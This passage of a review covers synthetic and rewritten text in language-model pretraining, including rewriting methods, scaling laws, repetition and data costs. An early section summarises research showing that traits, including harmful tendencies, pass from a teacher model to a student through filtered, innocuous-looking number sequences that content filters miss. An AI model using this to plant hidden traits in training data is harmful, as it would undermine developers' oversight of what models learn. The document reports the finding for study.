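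Filtering has not been shown to improve training. In a fine-tuning test, contamination did not lower accuracy, so there was no lost accuracy for filtering to recover. Removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. The tests were small and in English, and the synthetic text did not come from repeated rounds of training models on their predecessors' output.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

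Filtering by content can catch harmful data only if the data looks wrong in some way. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format and used the rest to fine-tune a student that had started from the same base model. The student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time to more than 60%, although the data never mentioned animals.

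Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through filtered numbers and step-by-step reasoning, and animal preferences passed through code. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not encode these traits in a way that every model could learn.

A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose training changed the teacher's parameters from the base by a small amount $\Delta$. On any set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same base and takes a small step to imitate those outputs changes its parameters in proportion to $J^{\top}J\Delta$. Its progress in the teacher's direction is proportional to

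$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step can therefore never move the student away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. A student with a different base has a different $J$, so the guarantee does not hold. Fine-tuning each round's model from the same base meets the condition for this kind of transfer, but training every model from new random weights does not.

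## Rewritten web text in current pretraining corpora

Ordinary web text has no answer key against which a developer could check synthetic text. Developers who generate text for pretraining therefore often give the model a human document and ask it to restate the contents. The American company Arcee AI relied heavily on such rewrites for Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, explain that the model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. The data company DatologyAI prepared the mix and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens:

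- about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages;
- about 1 trillion tokens of similar text in languages other than English;
- about 800 billion tokens of rewritten and improved computer code.

If all of this went into the mix once, the mix was about two fifths synthetic, and Trinity Large trained on roughly 7 trillion synthetic tokens. That is nearly half the total number of tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1.

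Large-scale rewriting is common. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that rewritten and augmented web text usually contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5, and that both OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, have reported using rewrites substantially or gaining from them. This is a second-hand account from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and it doesn't give token counts or the share of synthetic data for either company. According to *It's All Training* (2026), none of the internal datasets that leading laboratories have generated with their best models are public.

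### From one page to several training documents

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, proposed rewriting as a general method for pretraining data. It works like this:

1. The developer selects web pages. Maini and colleagues used C4, a noisy public web corpus, while DatologyAI first filters pages for quality.
2. A program cuts the pages into passages. Maini and colleagues set a limit of 300 tokens because rewriters often lost information from longer passages.
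3. A rewriter receives each passage with an instruction. One instruction asked for a paraphrase in "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". Others asked for text that a toddler would understand, for terse and difficult prose, or for questions and answers.
4. The developer repeats this with different instructions, so one passage yields several documents.
5. The developer mixes the rewrites with original pages. Maini and colleagues used equal amounts, so that the new model would also learn to handle typos and other untidy features of real web text.

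*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example of rewritten web text. A web page stated that the Delphi method, a way of polling experts, came from military work in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewriter turned this sentence into a question about the method's origin and an answer naming the same country, period and field, which changed the wording and format but kept the fact from the page.

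### Why a rewrite stays tied to its source

When a model generates text freely, both the subject and the wording come from its parameters. In rewriting, the subject comes from the human corpus. If $p(x)$ is the share of passage $x$ in that corpus and $R(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the rewriter turns it into $y$, the rewrites follow the distribution

$$q(y)=\sum_x p(x)\,R(y\mid x).$$

A developer who rewrites every passage leaves none out by chance. Text sampled freely from a model can miss a rare disease altogether, but if one of 1,000 source documents mentions the disease, the rewriting model at least receives the name in its input.

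The rewriter may still omit the name. Suppose it omits such a detail one time in ten. If every round rewrites the original document, each version has a 90% chance of including the detail. If each round rewrites the previous version, the detail has only a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. Five independent rewrites of the original would all omit the detail only once in 100,000 cases. But the omissions are unlikely to be independent, because a rewriter that drops an unusual name once will probably drop it again.

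Rewrites can also introduce claims from the model that writes them. Maini and colleagues compared the meaning of 1,000 passages and their rewrites, and concluded that the rewriter preserved the content without adding information. Yet a model trained only on rewrites scored 44% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, compared with 34% for a model trained on the original pages. The researchers suspect that the rewriter corrected misconceptions, but a rewriter could also introduce mistakes.

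A model may also have written the source page. The rewrite then draws only on another model's output, so pages published before ChatGPT's release are a safer source.

### What rewriting adds to the original pages

Maini and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts of C4 and rewrites of it. The model learned about three times as fast as one trained on C4 alone. It averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, while the C4-only model averaged 47.4%. On tests of specialist knowledge, it only matched a model trained on about ten times as much data. Maini and colleagues concluded that rewrites speed up learning but cannot supply new knowledge.

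DatologyAI examined what the gain depends on. For *BeyondWeb*, its researchers trained a series of models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. About half of each training set was human web text, and the other half varied:

| Other half of the training data | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same human text again | 45.5% |
| Different human text | 46.2% |
| Continuations of human text by a model | 46.2% |
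| Summaries of human pages | 46.7% |
| Textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a model | 47.1% |
| Rewrites of lower-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same high-quality pages | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full BeyondWeb method | 50.4% |

On these tests, rewrites improved scores more than an equal amount of new human text did, but that does not make them a better record of the world. The rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. Matching the benchmarks' format explains only part of the gain. Benchmarks consist largely of questions, and less than 4% of the web text was conversational, but raising the share of natural conversation to 50% improved accuracy by only 0.9 points.

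The 8-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model, trained on 180 billion tokens, scored 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for one trained on the public web corpus RedPajama. The BeyondWeb model passed the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens, which DatologyAI advertises as a 7.7-fold speed-up. Some of the speed-up comes from selection, because the BeyondWeb rewrites started from selected pages while RedPajama is only lightly filtered. A fairer comparison is with NVIDIA's rewrites of selected pages, which gave 61.1%.

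### Prompts and rewriters

In April 2026, researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and their collaborators compared the components of rewriting more systematically in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). They trained "student" models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, usually half rewrites and half original text, and scored them on 12 tests. Training on DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus, gave an average score of 13.8 points.

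The instruction to the rewriter mattered most. Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.1 and summaries 13.0, both below DCLM. Turning pages into math word problems gave 15.3, tables 14.8, FAQs 14.5, and tutorials 14.3. Continuations stray further from the source than paraphrases but scored higher, at 13.7, so staying close to the source does not by itself raise benchmark scores.

A few tests account for much of the improvement. With the best rewriter, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, students trained with the new formats did worse than the one trained on DCLM.

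Large rewriters brought little benefit. The table gives average scores for mathematics problems written by five sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

| Student's parameters | 270M rewriter | 1B rewriter | 4B rewriter | 12B rewriter | 27B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2B | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2B | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

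Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs that differed only in their random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little. No rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters was consistently better, although one instruction, which required the rewriter to plan before writing, worked better with 4 billion. In *BeyondWeb*, the gain shrank at a somewhat larger size, with accuracy rising by 1.5 points between rewriters of 1 and 3 billion parameters but by only 0.4 points between 3 and 8 billion. A rewriter does not need to have learned the facts in advance, because the source text contains them.

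Rewriting models that followed instructions more closely did not necessarily produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two equally small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen output contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But 115 of Qwen's outputs opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites in the four formats averaged 16.6 points, and those trained on Qwen's averaged 14.5.

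The researchers call Qwen's repetition "template collapse" and attribute the difference to it. That may be only part of the explanation, because SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks. Across a larger sample of rewriters, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower student scores (−0.29).

Original text remained useful with every format:

| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half original text |
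|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The improvement was mainly on tests of language and common sense. Similarly, Maini and colleagues had found that models trained on rewrites alone were much worse at predicting many kinds of human text, as measured by perplexity, probably because the rewrites were too clean.

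Niklaus and colleagues then used SmolLM2 and the four formats to build FinePhrase, a public dataset with 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text.

### Many versions of the same page

DatologyAI and Hugging Face tested data that they sell or publish, and judged it mainly by benchmarks. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University instead measured test loss on ordinary web pages, which gives rewrites no advantage for resembling a benchmark. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens. They added up to 32 rewrites of each document and repeated the data as often as was useful.

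With 32 rewrites per document, test loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Kim and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on human text would have needed 1.48 times as much of it to reach the same loss. About 3.7 billion tokens of rewrites therefore had about the same effect as roughly 96 million additional tokens of human text. The gain had almost levelled off by 32 rewrites per document.

Maini and colleagues had seen loss on C4 itself get slightly worse when they added rewrites. The Stanford researchers avoided this by adjusting the mixture and the number of repetitions for each amount of synthetic data. They also had very little human text, which makes any useful addition more valuable.

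Shuffling all the rewrites together hides that many come from the same page. Kim and colleagues therefore joined the rewrites of each page into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end. This raised the benefit from 1.48 to 1.64 times the human data. An alternative design splits the original into pieces and inserts, at each break, a model's explanation of how the next piece follows from what came before. This raised the benefit to 1.80 times.

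Megadocs allowed about five times as many training steps before the model began to overfit. With the training settings that suited separate rewrites, megadocs still had an advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

They also tried text sampled freely from a model trained on the same 200 million tokens. This text improved a single model. But when they averaged the predictions of many models, the lowest loss they could expect was 3.32 with the text and 3.31 without it. Rewrites and megadocs lowered that limit by at least 0.12.

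This fits the idea that rewriting adds something that free sampling does not, but the two kinds of text also came from different models. The rewriter was again Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the student. Kim and colleagues doubt that its extra knowledge explains the whole gain, because a student five times larger gained even more. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites.

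### SYNTH, a corpus without web text

*It's All Training* describes how the French company PleIAs trained on rewrites alone, using SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. PleIAs generated the corpus mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them about subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as vital.

A version of Gemma 3 wrote about 100 questions for every passage. Asking one large model for questions had produced a narrow range of phrasings, so a program first chose each question's type, difficulty, language and intended reader at random. Another model then received the question, the source passage and a related passage, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. For a fifth of the questions, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt.

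PleIAs trained these models on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of what a model learns from SYNTH comes from Gemini as well as from Wikipedia.

To test factual accuracy, the researchers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects from the source articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into single claims and compared each one with the article:

| Model | Training tokens | Correct share of checkable claims |
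|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.6B parameters | 158 billion | 79.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B parameters | about 36 trillion | 65.7% |
| SYNTH, 13B parameters, 1B active | 50 billion | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7B parameters, 1B active | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16B parameters, 2.8B active | about 2 trillion | 82.9% |

"Active" parameters are those the model uses to process any one token. The paper claims the highest precision in every size class, but OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, both trained largely on web text, scored slightly higher than the largest SYNTH model. SYNTH's achievement is to have come so close with far fewer training tokens. However, it had an advantage on the subjects tested because its training data contained about 100 questions on each source passage.

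The researchers also asked the models about 600 Wikipedia subjects that SYNTH does not cover. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the covered subjects. When it answered, only 62% of its checkable claims were correct. OLMoE declined for 7%, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. Training on refusals made the SYNTH model more cautious about subjects outside its sources, but it still often guessed wrongly and knew much less than OLMoE, which was trained on the web.

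PleIAs also trained two versions of its 0.6-billion-parameter model on human text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The SYNTH version scored 16 to 17 points higher than both on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions, even though the researchers had given the other two extra training in answering questions.

In a less favourable outside test, Niklaus and colleagues scored an earlier release of SYNTH at 10.0, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. They used a different model, much less training and different tests from SYNTH's developers, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. But the evidence for SYNTH's advantage over human text comes from the developers' own tests.

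PleIAs acknowledges that the choice of articles limits what its models can know and that the selection reflects the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors.

### Later rounds and rare facts

Most of these experiments cover a single round, in which a fixed rewriter produces text and a new model trains on it. Yu and Xiong ran several rounds, with models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters and mostly a tenth of the human text that scaling laws recommend. Whenever a model stopped improving, they used reinforcement learning to train the rewriter to produce text that the model could still learn from, while also rewarding good writing and faithfulness to the source. The rewriter then rephrased the whole human corpus again, and they added the new versions to the old data.

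Progress stopped after about three rounds. The researchers estimated that the procedure gave the benefit of 3.4 to 5.2 times as much human text as simple repetition did. They found no sign that the rewrites were converging on a few typical texts.

Every round used the original human documents, though, and the student's output never entered the training data. A laboratory would come closer to a closed loop if each new model rewrote the corpus for its successor. The facts would still come from human pages, but the rewriter's habits and omissions could build up from model to model. None of these studies tests that over several generations.

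They also do not measure the loss of rare facts directly, and benchmark scores and average test loss can easily miss it. PleIAs did test individual subjects, but the subjects its training data covered were common there by design. A more direct test would track facts that appear in only one or two source documents and count how many remain after rewriting and how many the new model learns.

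## What a synthetic token costs and how many are worth making

Laboratories rewrite human documents because they expect to run short of good human text. Whether a rewrite is worth making depends on what else they could do with the same money or computing power, such as acquire new human text, train on old text again or train a larger model. Several of the main scaling studies left the resources used to generate text out of that comparison, and including them changes the studies' conclusions.

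### How much human text there is

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that language models would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), an article about AI companies buying up old books on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), still gives the same window.

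Training sets have been growing towards that stock. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. Under the rule that text should grow with the square root of compute, a model trained with a hundred times Qwen3's compute should have about 360 trillion tokens. Yu and Xiong apply the same rule to the next generation of frontier models and conclude that human text will cover only about a tenth of what the rule recommends.

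### What a second or tenth pass is worth

The cheapest way to get more training tokens from a corpus is to repeat it. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four passes over the same text was nearly as good as training on fresh text, and many developers have used that figure since. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them with models trained for a single pass on varying amounts of fresh text.

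Suppose a model trains on a billion tokens four times and reaches the same loss as one trained once on 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The three billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token. By this measure, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one in every setting. Over eight passes, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter, but only to 0.65 at 300.

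The average value falls to one half after roughly

$$k_c\approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

passes, where $D$ is the number of training tokens including repeats and $N$ is the number of parameters. That is four to six passes for most of the small budgets Chai and Xiong tested and about ten for the largest.

They also compared each repeated run with one that used the same compute on fresh text. For $k$ passes over $T$ different tokens, the extra loss was about

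$$0.02\left[\frac{(k-1)\,N}{T}\right]^{1.07}$$

bits per byte. Bits per byte is test loss measured against the length of the text in bytes, which allows comparisons between models that divide text into different tokens. Larger models therefore suffer more from repetition of the same small corpus. With a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

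A fixed corpus also limits how much compute is useful. With half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest for a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 passes, and that a larger model or more passes would raise it. Where a comparison was possible, about a quarter of their runs with repeated data ended up worse than a model trained on the same text once.

Replaying one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. All these results come from small models and one training recipe. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its data, can change how low the loss goes.

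### Prices for human text

Little is publicly known about what AI companies pay for text. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 public data deals, covering news, images, academic work and users' posts. Only 16 had published prices, which totaled $677.3 million. News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to a deal worth about $250 million over five years, and Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year. Six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and the only published payment of that kind was $2,500.

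Token counts for news and forum deals are seldom disclosed, but books allow a rough calculation of the price per token. According to TMTPost, an executive at the publisher Packt said AI companies were offering about $10 per book for a permanent training licence, which he called economically unattractive. A book of 100,000 words holds about 133,000 tokens, so the offer is about $75 per million tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would require 7.5 million books and cost $75 million.

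Buying printed copies costs a similar amount. The same article, which draws on court papers and reporting by 404 Media, reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in one year on millions of books. Workers cut off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the paper for recycling. A judge ruled in June 2025 that this was fair use, but that downloading about seven million pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement compensates for past infringement, so it is a poor guide to the market price of text.

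If a small rewriter produces 10,000 tokens a second on a processor that rents for $2.50 an hour, a million tokens of rewrites cost about 7 cents, a thousandth of the price of licensed books. But rewrites mostly restate what is already in the corpus, so they add less new material than the books would. The developer must also pay to train on every token, which for a large model costs much more than generating it.

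### A scaling law that charges for rewriting

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count both costs. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, of which a fraction $R$ are rewrites by a model with $N_r$ parameters, they put the total compute at

$$C_{\text{total}}=6ND+4N_rRD.$$

Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. Rewriting takes two FLOPs per rewriter parameter to read each source token and two to write each new one. This assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source. Dividing the second term by the first gives the surcharge for rewriting:

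$$\frac{4N_rRD}{6ND}=\frac23\,R\,\frac{N_r}{N}.$$

If 32% of the training tokens are rewrites, generating them with a 1.7-billion-parameter model adds about 21% to the cost of training a model of the same size, but less than 2% to the cost of training a 22-billion-parameter model.

To decide how many rewrites to buy, the developer also needs to know how they affect the loss. The researchers use the formula

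$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E(R)+F(R,D,T).$$

The terms with $N$ and $D$ are the usual ones, which shrink as the model and the dataset grow. $E(R)$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It depends on $R$ because a perfect model of the training mixture is still an imperfect model of the test text:

$$E(R)=E_0-\lambda_n\ln\!\big(1-(1-\rho_n)R\big)-\lambda_s\ln\!\big(\rho_s+(1-\rho_s)R\big).$$

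This divides the test text into a part that human training text covers better, with weight $\lambda_n$, and a part that rewrites cover better, with weight $\lambda_s$. $\rho_n$ measures how densely rewrites cover the first part compared with human text, and $\rho_s$ measures how densely human text covers the second part compared with rewrites. As $R$ rises, the loss on the first part grows and the loss on the second shrinks, so the total has a single minimum.

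The last term is a penalty for repeating the $T$ available human tokens:

$$F=P\,(1-R)^s\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)_{+}.$$

The fraction is the number of passes over the human text, and the plus sign keeps the penalty at zero until the first pass is complete. Rewrites reduce the penalty by replacing some repeats and diluting the rest, and the factor $(1-R)^s$ represents the dilution. The researchers estimate $P$, $s$ and the other constants from their training runs.

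The formula assumes that rewrites change the limit a model's loss approaches, but not how quickly adding parameters or tokens brings the loss closer to that limit. A statistical test found small departures from this assumption, but they never changed the best model size by more than one step on the researchers' grid.

### With plenty of human text

In the first setting, human text is unlimited and compute is scarce. Roberts and colleagues trained several hundred models on eleven mixtures of human text and rewrites, ranging from no rewrites to only rewrites. The human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase, which Niklaus and colleagues made with the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. Roberts and colleagues measured loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 equally weighted text sources, and used the formula to forecast the results of much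 larger runs.

The best rewrite fraction rose from under 10% at $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs to 32% at $10^{22}$. The extra compute needed to generate rewrites explains the rise. At the smallest budget, the best model has only about 290 million parameters, and using rewrites for a third of its tokens would more than double the compute for the run. If generating rewrites took no compute, the formula would give a best fraction of about 33% at every budget.

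The fitted values of $E(R)$ show how little the exact fraction matters once there are some rewrites in the mixture:

| Rewrite fraction | Loss with unlimited model and data (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 |
| 10% | 0.730 |
| 32% | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.725 |
| 100% | 0.790 |

The first tenth brings more than 90% of the available gain.

To check the forecast, the researchers trained four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each. Each took $10^{22}$ FLOPs of training, less than a three-thousandth of what Meta spent on the largest Llama 3.1. Besides Paloma, they tested question answering, mathematics and code, again by how well the models predicted the right answers:

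| Model | Paloma | Questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 0.731 | 1.328 | 1.042 |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.700 | 0.842 | 0.587 |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.698 | 0.820 | 0.568 |
| 100% rewrites | 1.052 | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.529 |
| The rewriter, SmolLM2-Instruct | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.426 |

The forecast for the 32% mixture was within 1.1% of the measured Paloma loss, even after a 33-fold extrapolation in compute. But the losses for the 32% and 50% mixtures differ by only half a percent, and the researchers tested nothing between 0% and 32% at this scale. The runs confirm that a moderate share of rewrites is better than either extreme, but they don't show that 32% is better than 15%.

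The best fraction depends on the task. The formula puts it at 77% for question answering with very large budgets, and at 100% for mathematics and code. FineWeb-Edu contains little mathematics or code, while SmolLM2 had trained on both, so the rewrites probably passed on knowledge that the human pages lacked. These forecasts were less accurate. When the researchers trained models at the predicted optimum for each task, the loss was 4% higher than forecast for question answering, 14% higher for mathematics and 32% higher for code.

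Lower loss did not always mean higher accuracy. With 32% rewrites, accuracy on the questions rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%. On TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems included in the mathematics score, models trained with rewrites did worse than the one trained without them.

The gain on Paloma is just as uneven. About a third of it comes from one source, a collection of programming languages, and more than two fifths from five social-media sources. The 32% mixture was no better than human text alone on C4, an ordinary web corpus, and only slightly better on Wikipedia. Across the 16 sources, the fitted best fraction tended to be higher where the model trained only on human text did badly, though the pattern could be chance. The rewrites seem to have worked mostly by filling gaps in a narrow corpus.

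The results therefore depend heavily on the corpus. When the researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment with DCLM, a stronger collection of web pages, the best fraction fell to about 8%, even without counting the resources used for generation. The gain shrank from 0.082 to 0.006 bits per byte.

### Whether a model can outdo its rewriter

The 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewrites predicted 10 of the 16 Paloma sources better than SmolLM2-Instruct, the model that produced the rewrites, while using about a tenth of the training compute. The model trained without rewrites outperformed SmolLM2-Instruct on only six. So the rewriter's performance did not limit that of the model trained on its output.

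However, some of the ten wins were narrow, and the rewriter is a chat version of SmolLM2. Instruction tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The untuned SmolLM2 scored 0.943 on Paloma, clearly better than the new model's 0.983, and the new model beat it on only 3 of the 16 sources.

Roberts and colleagues also leave the rewriter's training out of the budget. Training SmolLM2 took about $1.1\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, 11 times as much as training the model that learned from its output. Leaving this out is reasonable for a developer who downloads a free rewriter, but a frontier lab has no stronger model to use.

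### With five billion human tokens

In the second setting, Roberts and colleagues limited the human text to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, all crawled before 2023, and trained their own rewriters on it instead of borrowing one. These rewriters had 550 million to 3 billion parameters and could not follow instructions, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on rewrites of 1,000 documents by GLM-5.2, a much stronger Chinese model. This added only 7 million outside tokens. Each rewriter then restated the 5 billion tokens repeatedly, and the researchers trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of human text and rewrites.

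The researchers measured compute budgets in passes over the human text, from 3 to 24. For the largest model, the best fraction of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. The largest budget is enough for 120 billion training tokens without rewrites, but only about 81 billion with 71% rewrites, because generating them uses part of the compute. With that mix, however, the model trains on each human document fewer than five times instead of 24. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens lose half their value at close to five passes.

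At every model size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone. The size of the advantage depends on which human-only checkpoint is used for comparison. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best mixture reached a Paloma loss of about 1.16. The human-only run had a loss of 1.51 after 24 passes but 1.24 at its best checkpoint, which is the one a careful developer would use. Training on rewrites alone gave 1.26 at its best checkpoint, so human text was still needed to match the mixture.

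Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget. For question answering, human text alone was better for the largest model up to a budget of 6 passes, and for the smallest model at all but one budget. Errors by the rewriters are a plausible reason. The published examples include faulty arithmetic, invented details and a biology passage that contradicts its source, but nobody has measured how common these errors were.

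This experiment is one round of the data-feedback loop, with the original human documents kept in the mixture. It shows that a model can improve on a predecessor of the same size by training partly on that predecessor's rewrites, with little outside help. It does not show how long the improvement would last if the new model became the next rewriter. The researchers tested only four rewriting styles and one source corpus in this setting. The formula also gave too low a fraction for the largest model at the two biggest budgets, 47% instead of 71%, which raised the loss by about 1%.

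### When generation counts as free

Three earlier studies fitted scaling laws to synthetic data without charging for its generation. The surcharge formula gives a rough idea of what they left out:

| Study | Generator's parameters | Trained model's parameters | Synthetic share | Generation cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, plenty of human text | 1.7B | 22B | 32% | 2% |
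| Roberts and colleagues, scarce human text | 3B | 3B | 71% | 47% |
| Paraphrases for small models | 1.7B | 600M | 50% (example) | 95% |
| Rephrased web pages | 7B | 1B | 33% | 155% |
| Mathematics problems | 123B | 8B | 100% | over 500% |

The rephrased pages come from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study in which researchers, mainly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss as models trained on web text alone, with a fifth to a tenth as many tokens. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web text. The best share of rephrased pages settled near 30%, in line with the optimum Roberts and colleagues give for the case where rewrites are free.

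Including the cost of generation reduces that speed-up. For a 1-billion-parameter model, each training token in the mixture costs about 2.6 times as much as a token of plain web text, so a speed-up of five to ten times falls to two to four times. The mixture is still worth making, but a developer who wanted only one small model might do better with fewer rewrites or a smaller rewriting model.

For *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a program that combined concepts from several web documents into new mathematics questions and had language models answer them. Further training on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They fitted a curve to the results and predicted that gains would fade after about 300 billion tokens.

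That plateau lies at nearly 70 times the size of their largest dataset. At 4 trillion tokens, the fitted curves oddly predict that the 3-billion-parameter model would outperform the 8-billion-parameter one, 84.4% to 83.2%. The 300 billion figure is best read as a guess about one kind of mathematics data, and it doesn't apply directly to general pretraining.

A developer would probably stop earlier because of the compute required. On the fitted curve, going from 50 billion to 300 billion tokens raises the larger model's score by only 3 points. Roberts and colleagues report that the generator had 123 billion parameters, so generating each token takes at least five times as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter model on it. A laboratory could spread that compute across many models by training them on the same problems. Reuse matters for rewrites too, because the budget formula counts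 all the compute used to generate them toward a single model.

### Do larger models gain less?

The strongest evidence that gains from synthetic tokens fade comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a study of paraphrases by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on a fixed set of human documents, plus either repeats or paraphrases of those documents. They then calculated how many fresh human tokens each additional token was worth. As they added more tokens, the total value levelled off, at a lower limit for larger models.

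Their fitted formula gives these limits for models with 20 human tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50M parameters | 11 times the original text | 18 times |
| 600M parameters | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7B parameters | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, even endless paraphrasing would help no more than adding 3% more human text. But that row extrapolates from models less than a tenth as large, and the limit for paraphrasing falls so steeply with model size that small errors in the formula could change the estimate substantially.

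Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model, which improved markedly with 32% rewrites, as a counterexample. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they were measured on different kinds of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis measured loss on documents from the same corpus as their human training text. Roberts and colleagues averaged over sources that differed greatly from their human training text, and their large model hardly improved on ordinary web text. Paraphrases may well stop helping a large model predict more of the same text while still teaching it formats and subjects that the text lacks.

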